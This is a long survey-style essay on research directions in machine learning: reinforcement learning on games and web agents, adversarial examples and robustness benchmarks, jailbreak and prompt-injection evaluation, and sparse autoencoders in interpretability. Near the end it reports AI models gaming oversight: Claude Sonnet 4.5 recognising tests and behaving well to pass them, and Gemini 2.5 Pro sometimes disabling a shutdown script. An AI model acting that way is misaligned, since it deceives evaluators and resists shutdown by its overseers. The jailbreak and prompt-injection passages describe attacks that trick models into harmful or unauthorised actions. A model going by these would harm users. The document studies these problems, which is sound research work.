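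In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public, winning 99.4% and losing to 29 teams. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which human players abandoned the game, it still won 99.0%.

The program played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and fixed scripts bought its equipment. It received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game instead of reading the screen, because OpenAI wanted to study strategy and drawing every frame of every training game would have taken too much computation. Universe, by contrast, required an agent to learn to see and act at the same time, and in real time.

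Dota 2 also gave the agent far more feedback. At the start of the project, OpenAI chose a list of rewards based on team members' knowledge of the game. A win was worth 5 points, an enemy tower at least 2.25 and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death cost 1. An agent that played badly for half an hour could still learn throughout the game. OpenAI could also run a huge number of games in parallel without risk, whereas an agent practising on real websites might book real flights.

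Berner and colleagues ran a small test in which their Dota 2 agent received a reward only for winning or losing, although a game takes about 20,000 decisions. The agent learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently, so frequent rewards were a great help but not strictly necessary. The more basic difference between Dota 2 and web tasks is probably that somebody wins every game of Dota 2, as in Go, so even clumsy play earns a reward. A web task has no opponent, so a clumsy agent may never earn one.

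Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous game between two opposing teams that a computer could simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. Office work does not fit that description. OpenAI Five showed that reinforcement learning could master a long, complicated game with hidden information, but it made hardly any progress toward an agent that could use a computer.

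### What Karpathy and Yao concluded

Andrej Karpathy worked on both Universe and World of Bits. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the whole period of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep" by OpenAI and the rest of the field. He had been suspicious of games at the time because he wanted an AI that was something like an accountant, and he couldn't see how games would lead to one.

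He was just as critical of his own web agent, which he called "way too early, so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". He said an agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets too little reward to learn, however much computing power it uses. His agent lacked what he calls the power of representation, which a network acquires by pretraining on large amounts of text. Researchers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and he thinks the language models had to come first.

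Karpathy describes two different mistakes. If he is right about games, they were a poor proxy, and better game-playing would not have produced the accountant he describes. The web agent project had the right goal but lacked a prerequisite, so nobody yet had what Hamming would call an attack on the problem.

Yao explains the missing prerequisite by dividing reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. For a long time, researchers compared algorithms and treated the other two as fixed. OpenAI's plan improved on this by taking environments seriously, but its agents still started with no prior knowledge. A language model has learned from text that a button marked "Search" starts a search, and that kind of knowledge raises odds of 1 in 100 to something like 1 in 2. Yao concludes that researchers had their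 priorities backwards and that the algorithm may be the least important part.

Yao's early work suggests that pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019 he built an agent for text-based games on top of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to other games. He thinks the second missing part was reasoning, which lets the agent write out thoughts before it acts. In theory this should make learning harder. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, a random choice is worth half a million on average, but with endless empty boxes added, it is worth nothing. Useless thoughts are like the empty boxes. Yao thinks reasoning helps anyway because pretraining exposes a model to so many similar situations that it can pick out the useful thoughts. He offers this as an intuition. Language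 models also grew much larger in the same years, so his history can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning alone.

By late 2026, agents that combine pretraining, reasoning and reinforcement learning work on computers alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karpathy's goal of an agent that does knowledge work was a good one, but he and his colleagues had no way to reach it in 2016.

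### Sutton's defence of learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models were the detour. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that intelligence means achieving goals, and that a model trained to imitate human text has no goal that would make one output better than another. In his view, learning that builds on such a model starts "in the wrong place". His argument rests on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that improve with more computing. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, fits this argument.

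In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict a generation of agents that will gain superhuman abilities mostly by learning from their own experience. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine human knowledge does not answer the "deepest question" in AI, which is how a machine can learn for itself.

Patel objected that language models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so reinforcement learning on top of a language model seems to work. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to calculation, and that an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. They disagree about whether human knowledge gives an agent a useful start or locks researchers into a method that will stop improving. Sutton admits that human knowledge could in principle be a good start,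 but he expects trouble because, in his experience, researchers who begin that way become attached to it.

The success of agents since 2025 counts against the strong version of his view, and by 2026 he was putting it more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson and says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, does not object to pretraining. The two complain that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stop changing once people start to use it. They want agents that keep learning while they work, because no training set can cover everything an agent will meet.

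This is a defence of the question, not of Universe as OpenAI built it. The project's central promise was that its agents, which started from scratch, would carry skills over from one task to another. Sutton himself told Patel that researchers have no good automated methods for producing such transfer. He also said he was content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades, because he had occasionally been proved right. Such persistence has sometimes succeeded in AI, as it did for Hinton with neural networks, but researchers who persisted and were wrong get little attention.

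### What the games period left behind

The other reply to Karpathy is that work on games produced tools that language models later needed. OpenAI Five learned with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017. After each batch of play, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, but it limits how far a single round can go. It does so by maximising the average of

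min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2) · *A*)

*A* is how much better the action turned out than expected, and *ρ* is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps *ρ* between 0.8 and 1.2, the limits that Berner and colleagues used. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the agent gains from raising it to 12% but not from raising it further in that round. This limits how much one lucky game can change a strategy that took months to learn.

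OpenAI later used PPO to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a reward based on people's preferences between answers. That an algorithm used on games also worked for language is the best evidence that the period was not wasted. This evidence is weaker if Yao is right to list PPO among the algorithms that got too much attention. If the algorithm matters least, another one might have done nearly as well, and the larger gain may have been a group of engineers who had learned to run reinforcement learning at a very large scale.

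Gym also outlasted the plan it was part of. It became the standard interface for reinforcement-learning research, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes its maintained successor. OpenAI's own Dota 2 software followed the Gym interface. OpenAI released Universe and Gym in the same year, and Gym, the more modest tool, lasted because people could use it for whatever question they had.

### What anyone could have known in 2016

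Both of Universe's main problems were publicly known before its release. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 that rewards in reinforcement learning are often sparse and delayed. In July 2016, in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea worked on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games in which random exploration rarely finds a reward. To get around this, they started the agent's training from points that human players had reached.

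Transfer between tasks was just as doubtful. The month Universe launched, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016) that a network that had learned to navigate a maze would be "completely lost" if the maze's colour changed. OpenAI knew this and presented Universe as a way to work on the problem, and said that the full range of tasks was beyond current techniques.

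Nobody in 2016 could have been expected to see that predicting internet text would teach a network how to use a website. Little suggested it before the Transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-2 in 2019. But OpenAI's own results contained a clue, since imitating people had solved browser tasks that trial and error could not. The company naturally planned to collect a large set of human demonstrations. It was right that agents needed human knowledge, but recordings of people's clicks were scarce, and far more of that knowledge was available as text.

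Karpathy's verdict that the team should not have worked on web agents at all is therefore harsher than the evidence at the time supports. A small project could have explored the question, and OpenAI could easily have tested for the obstacle by taking one ten-step task and checking whether an agent ever earned a reward. Instead, it secured games from major publishers and built infrastructure for a thousand tasks before any agent could earn a reward on a task of that length.

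The comparison with ImageNet could also have been a warning. Even the first contest's winner labelled most of the photographs correctly by the contest's measure, so the contest could separate better methods from worse ones long before any of them was good. On a long web task, every agent of 2016 would have scored zero, which would have given researchers no way to compare methods and agents no signal to learn from. OpenAI did include easier tasks on which agents could make progress, but learning to play Pong brought an agent no closer to booking a flight.

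## Adversarial examples: thousands of papers on a simplified problem

OpenAI's web agents had a realistic goal but no score that could tell better methods from worse ones. Researchers trying to make image classifiers hard to fool have long had a precise score and have published thousands of papers. Critics argue that this score has little to do with the security problems that were supposed to justify the work.

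An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network that labelled a photograph correctly could mislabel it after changes too small for people to see. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

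### The standard version of the problem

Most defence papers study one formal version of the problem. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker receives a photograph and may change each number by at most a fixed amount, usually 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Programs often rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which is why papers write the limit as 8/255. A defence is scored by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the worst permitted change:

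robust accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min [*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ]

Here *N* is the number of test images, *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is its correct label and *f* is the model. The bracket is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over every change *δ* within the limit, so an image counts only if no permitted change produces a mistake. The usual test images come from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks.

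Testers can't check every permitted change to an image, so they use software to search for a harmful one. If the search fails, they count the image as safe, although a better search might have succeeded. For example, if a search finds harmful changes for 4,000 of 10,000 images, the defence's reported robust accuracy is 60%. If another researcher later finds them for 2,000 more, it falls to 40%. The reported score is therefore an upper bound, which further searches can lower but not raise.

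Researchers can sometimes prove a minimum as well. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most such methods either fail on large datasets or need far more computation, and that the proven minimum is usually well below the ceiling.

This version of the problem spread partly because it needs no human judge. Testers assume that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label, so a computer can score thousands of altered images. Different teams can then compare their defences by a single number. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, who helped establish the approach, intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

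### Carlini's part in making it standard

Carlini and his doctoral adviser, David Wagner, also helped make this version standard with a 2017 paper on how to test neural networks. Earlier papers had often failed to define what counted as a "close" image, or had used unusual measures. Carlini and Wagner tested models under all the common measures of distance and compared their results with earlier methods. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) writes that he thinks this played a fairly big part in making those distances standard.

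Carlini regrets that the paper mentioned only small changes. In many real situations, an attacker can alter an input heavily or invent a new one. He and Wagner studied small changes because they are harder for the attacker, and someone who can fool a model with a small change can also do it with a large one. But they did not explain this, so a reader could easily have assumed that real attackers face the same limit.

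The first conference to consider the paper rejected it, and the reviewers found "no real insights". Five years after publication, it was the sixth most-cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini calls citations "truly a terrible metric of impact", because his paper had more of them than work on cryptography that he considers about 100 times as important. He attributes his choice of topic mostly to luck, since in 2016 the subject was new enough to have easy questions left and mature enough for him to ask them clearly. The distances the paper helped to standardise shaped much later work, but he thinks somebody else would have written it just as well.

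The paper's success changed how Carlini chooses problems. He used to enjoy working on whatever interested him, but once people expected important work from him, he stopped writing papers he knew were unimportant. Hamming had warned famous scientists against doing this. Carlini adds that the success also lets him take more risks.

### The objection that the game is unrealistic

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed more than fifty defence papers, many of which claimed to improve security. Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these limits, and could not find a compelling one.

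The most common justification in these papers was an attack on self-driving cars, in which someone subtly alters a stop sign so that a car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes expertise and may not work, while anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny changes helps in none of these cases. If it also misreads ordinary signs more often, as many defended models would, it could make the car less safe.

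The limit on each pixel is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes many of the pixel values by far more than 8. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on changes outside its limit. Nobody had broken the defence within that limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left each digit readable.

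Gilmer and colleagues therefore consider robust accuracy a bad proxy for security. They add that the best solutions to the toy problem had come from training models directly for that score, and that these solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, although Goodfellow had hoped they would.

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper and recorded some disagreement in it. He argued that research on small changes can be useful basic science if it reveals how neural networks work or fail. He also thought that a defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs may be worth having, depending on how often the system will be attacked.

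### Thirteen defences that did not hold up

Even on the simplified problem, many reported scores were wrong. By the time Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper, three papers by Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than originally reported. The usual explanation was that researchers had tested each defence only with standard attacks that did not take it into account.

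Testing then improved. Almost no defence papers in 2017 included tests designed for the particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that all thirteen were substantially weaker than claimed. Most gave no more protection than the baseline model they were meant to improve on. Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors before submitting the paper, and every team accepted the finding except one, which did not reply.

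Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they did not pick defences for being easy to break, and they reported on every one they selected. They needed no new techniques, so the original teams could have found the weaknesses themselves. A researcher who has just invented a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, and reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers despite the weaknesses.

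Tramèr and colleagues blame poor testing. Schwinn and colleagues largely agree, arguing that the field chased better benchmark numbers without checking them rigorously. Gilmer and colleagues also blame the question itself. Both explanations can be right, since researchers who chose a more realistic question could still test their own work too gently, and better testing would not make the stop-sign story more plausible.

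### How far the score has risen

The failures led researchers to build a shared test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020, runs the same four attacks on every model and accepts results from outsiders who find a stronger attack. Its organisers wrote that after more than 3,000 papers it was still unclear which methods really worked.

On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, a 2019 model scored 59.53%, according to RobustBench's software page. The best models reached about 66% in late 2020, then 70.69% and 71.07% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 74%, and *MeanSparse* (2024) raised it to 75.28%. That was still the highest score when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 models for this test in July 2026, and none of those models was newer than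 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy on attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their record model had needed a little over 10²¹ calculations.

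They also showed some of the altered images to people, who labeled only about 90% of them correctly. In the rest, the permitted change had made the picture no longer look like its label. The human test was small, but it suggests that the assumption behind automatic scoring sometimes fails. If so, a perfect score would require a model to give answers that people consider wrong, and the record of 75.28% should be compared with about 90% rather than 100%.

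Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy, and Bunzel complains that papers rarely say how much. The record model labels 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary model manages 99.5%. It therefore makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are, as Goodfellow said. Suppose that attackers have altered a share *q* of the images a system receives and that the ordinary model gets all of these wrong. The two models' accuracies, in per cent, are

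ordinary: 99.5 × (1 − *q*)

robust: 93.6 × (1 − *q*) + 75.3 × *q*

The robust model does better only if *q* is above about 7.3%. Goodfellow and two colleagues had made a similar calculation for a 2018 defence and got 7.1%. Few systems that sort photographs are attacked that often, and the calculation favours the robust model by assuming that attackers keep to the 8/255 limit.

Researchers still use the test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 50.45% for a low-compute method of training small networks, 0.46 percentage points higher than the best earlier method of that kind. This is a clear local success, and such figures are probably more trustworthy than they used to be, after the retesting of the past decade. But the result is very little evidence of whether anyone can now protect a real system.

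### The case for the simplified problem

The main argument for studying the small-change problem is that it is the easy case. An attacker who can do anything can also make a small change, so a model that fails against small changes cannot be secure against an unrestricted attacker. Carlini, Tramèr and two colleagues wrote in 2025 that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully limited problems, "we have little hope" with the broader ones.

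This argument is sound for a classifier that has to withstand every attack on its own, but weaker for a whole system, which may not need such a classifier. A car that can stop safely at a junction with no sign does not depend on reading stop signs correctly. The argument also supports working on the easy problem only as a test of whether the field is ready for harder ones. It does not imply that a rise from 60% to 75% brings the harder ones closer, and the MNIST result suggests that it may not.

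A better reason, perhaps, is that a precise problem exposes false claims. Because every paper used the same rules, Tramèr and colleagues could show that thirteen published robustness figures were too high, and the defences' inventors could not reply that they had meant something else. The rules also help reveal faulty tests. If a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, the test must be faulty, because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one. The test is also faulty if a defence survives an attacker who may change an image without limit, since that attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

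RobustBench's organisers also list benefits outside security. In some studies, networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs were easier to interpret and adapted better to new tasks. These benefits may matter more than the security claims, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning in general. But few of the papers they surveyed had given that as the reason for the work.

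### From images to language models

By 2025 much of the field had moved on to language models, whose weaknesses clearly matter in practice. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this shift had made matters worse. The team, which included Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years showing that defences for image classifiers did not work, warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. A later version, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and warns that the work may already be failing.

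Their clearest case is the jailbreak, text that gets a language model to ignore its safeguards and produce something harmful. The table compares jailbreaks with the older problem, using points from Rando and colleagues and from Schwinn and colleagues.

| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | The model gives the wrong label | The model produces "harmful" text, which has no formal definition |
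| What the attacker may do | Change each number by at most 8/255 | Write anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| Who decides whether it worked | A computer compares two labels | Usually another language model |
| Strongest attacks | Automatic | Often devised by people |
| Models under test | Mostly public and fixed | Often private, with unannounced updates |

Using one language model to judge another can produce meaningless scores. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter will block those 80 and let the other 20 through. The judge then scores those 20 as harmless, so the defence gets a perfect score even though users still receive them. Replacing the judge with people helps only partly, because people without expert knowledge may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

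Faulty tests of defences are also harder to detect with language models. With images, an attack with no limits should always succeed, so if a defence survives one, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often failed even when the model had no special defence. A failed attack may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and researchers have no simple way to tell which.

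A language model's overall score on a security benchmark can also depend partly on what its developer wanted it to do, not just on how well it resists attacks. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to refuse such requests, so those models do badly even without an attack.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is finally working on the right problem and that real problems are naturally harder to define. They grant that researchers could invent toy versions of the problem for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, and have mostly chosen not to. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but security depends on the worst attack, and they see barely any improvement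 there. Companies can also protect users by adding filters and other safeguards around a model, but the more complicated and secret these systems become, the harder they are for outsiders to check.

Critics of the image work wanted researchers to study realistic attackers. Many now do, but they have given up much of what made it possible to catch mistakes. A researcher has to choose between a score that means little outside the test and a relevant result that others may be unable to check. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it is meant to reveal a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the first purpose, a convincing demonstration can be enough, even without an exact measure of harm. For the second, they recommend a narrow and formal problem. Schwinn and colleagues similarly propose measuring one kind of harm at a time on models that anyone can download.

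Some realistic problems do have clear outcomes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Whether the agent sent an unauthorised email is a matter of fact, and some test environments already check such outcomes without a judge. But the attacker can write anything, so testers cannot be sure they have tried the worst case. These environments are also simulations, and adding tasks takes time and money, so a good score covers only the situations that someone has built.

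## Sparse autoencoders: a method judged by its own measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network does its calculations. Nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation looks like, so researchers can't count mistakes as they can when defending image classifiers. From late 2023, much of the field worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to name. Researchers steadily improved SAEs on the method's own two measures, but simpler methods usually did as well or better on practical tasks.

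### Why neurons seemed to be the wrong unit

Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, for every input. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that this often fails because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

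The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could store five concepts, with "dog" as 0.5 on one neuron and 0 on the other. Anthropic's team also trained a tiny network to store 400 features with only 30 neurons. Two concepts that occur together can look like a third, so superposition works well only if few concepts are present at once. SAEs rely on the same assumption to separate concepts.

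### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

An SAE is a second, simpler network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It has to make the copy out of a long list of building blocks called latents. Each latent *i* has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ, which is a pattern across the neurons, and a strength *f*ᵢ that depends on the input. If *x* is the list of activations, the copy is

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

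Training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing the strengths to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which penalises inaccurate copies. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*, which penalises using many latents for each input. Some versions penalise the total strength of the latents instead of the number used. Both terms are needed because the SAE could otherwise use one latent per neuron and copy everything without separating any concepts, or, with only the sparsity penalty, activate no latents.

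Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has learned three directions: "cat" is (1, 0), "car" is (0, 1) and "music" is (0.6, 0.8). The activations for some text are (3, 4.5), and *λ* is 1.

| Active latents | Copy | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 29.25 | 0 | 29.25 |
| Music 5.4 | (3.24, 4.32) | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Music 5, car 0.5 | (3, 4.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
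| Cat 3, car 4.5 | (3, 4.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lowest loss comes from "music" alone. If the text was about a song that briefly mentions a car, the SAE has found the main subject and dropped the car. Lowering *λ* to 0.01 would bring the car back, since the loss would then be 0.02 with two latents and 0.10 with "music" alone. But the last two rows would still tie, although one describes a song about a car and the other a cat with a car. Over millions of inputs, training favours directions that describe many activations with a low loss. These may well be real concepts, but the loss does not measure meaning.

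### Two numbers that kept improving

Any team could automatically measure how accurately its SAE copied a model's activations and how many latents were active, plot one against the other, and show that its new SAE was more accurate with the same number of active latents. Researchers released at least eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024. A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda spent much of 2024 on this work and developed some of these designs.

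The reported errors were worse than they looked. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Replacing several layers' activations could worsen its predictions further.

Papers often hid this by reporting the share of the loss "recovered". Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0, rises to 2.5 when the SAE's copy replaces the layer's activations, and rises to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may be equivalent to undoing much of the model's training. Leo Gao, a developer of one of the eight designs, agreed with Bushnaq that this comparison gives misleadingly high numbers. Nanda replied that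 researchers did not know how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

Scores for how understandable the latents are had weaknesses too. These scores depend on how well a language model can describe a latent from text that activates it, then use that description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The Google DeepMind team pointed out that an SAE could score very well if most of its latents responded to particular pairs of words while a few others did all the copying uninterpretably. Researchers have also trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often can't distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on networks that have learned something.

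More fundamentally, nobody had a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody could check an SAE's latents against it. A more accurate reconstruction of the model's activations could mean that the SAE had found more of those concepts, or only that it had found a more efficient code. One way around this is to test whether an SAE lets people do something useful that they couldn't do without it.

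### Tests against simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, published such a test. They wanted to detect whether a user was asking a language model for help with something harmful, even when the request came with a jailbreak. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The alternative was a probe that used only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues expected this probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

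They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of jailbreak that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming sentence into capital letters. The score was the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the test prompts.

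No single SAE latent could separate even the training prompts well. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind. On unfamiliar prompts, however, they did worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team ran a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by up to 0.048, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

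One task is weak evidence, particularly when the linear probe was so good that an SAE could at best have tied with it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from easy ones such as recognising basketball players to hard ones such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. To imitate a real choice of method, they picked the best of several ordinary methods for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, then did the same with SAE probes among the candidates. If they had reported whichever method did best on the final examples, lucky wins would have counted in favour of SAEs.

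With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have helped SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half of the labels at random, or tested on a different kind of text. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent was specific to the English phrase, and the ordinary probe generalised better.

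An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. It used each latent's highest value over a whole prompt, whereas most of the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved how the ordinary probes used the whole prompt, and the share fell to 8.7%.

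In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a pattern. Several times, a promising result for SAEs shrank or disappeared once they worked as hard on the alternative. Their negative result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to do better. They also compared the eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the older to the newer ones, even though SAEs had been getting better at copying their input for more than a year.

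Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. But Smith and colleagues cite a separate organisation, Apollo Research, which found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

A reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose these comparisons. A concept such as "the second sentence follows from the first" may combine many smaller concepts, so a probe limited to a few latents would miss most of it, while an ordinary probe can use everything. Smith and colleagues had become unsure of their prediction for similar reasons. This is a good objection, and it limits what the tests show. They are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something a researcher can already name and label, but much weaker evidence about using SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for.

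### The DeepMind team's change of direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped prioritizing SAEs in March 2025 and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. In December it published a broader change of plan, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and decided to choose problems based on their relevance to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

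Under the new plan, a project starts from a "North Star". Li and Krishna had used this phrase for a fundamental problem that guides a whole field, but here it means a smaller goal on the way to safe AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, and are supposed to ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. The team decided that lower reconstruction error had been a bad proxy by that standard, because nobody could say how low it had to be or what a given improvement made possible. The team also thought it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs would make networks understandable.

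The plan also calls for trying the simplest methods first. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, misaligned behaviour seemed to have dropped to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team there found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between just two contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

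The DeepMind team had a similar experience when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its work and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

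Google DeepMind concedes that its new proxies can mislead as well. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss a strategic liar. So the team tells researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy might diverge from the goal. It also accepts curiosity-driven exploration, but suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that could confirm the findings. Lindsey, whose team it admires, finds such tasks useful at the end of a project but is wary of using them to guide the work earlier.

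### What SAEs found, and the argument for curiosity

SAEs have been most useful for discovery. Researchers used them to find that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and that a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. Blinded investigators also used them to uncover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

SAEs also helped researchers find mistakes in data. In the harmful-intent project, an SAE latent for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts suspiciously well, and Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless ones contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison with the linear probe. The correction probably helped the probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to flag ungrammatical sentences in a well-known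 dataset, including many labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences from the dataset.

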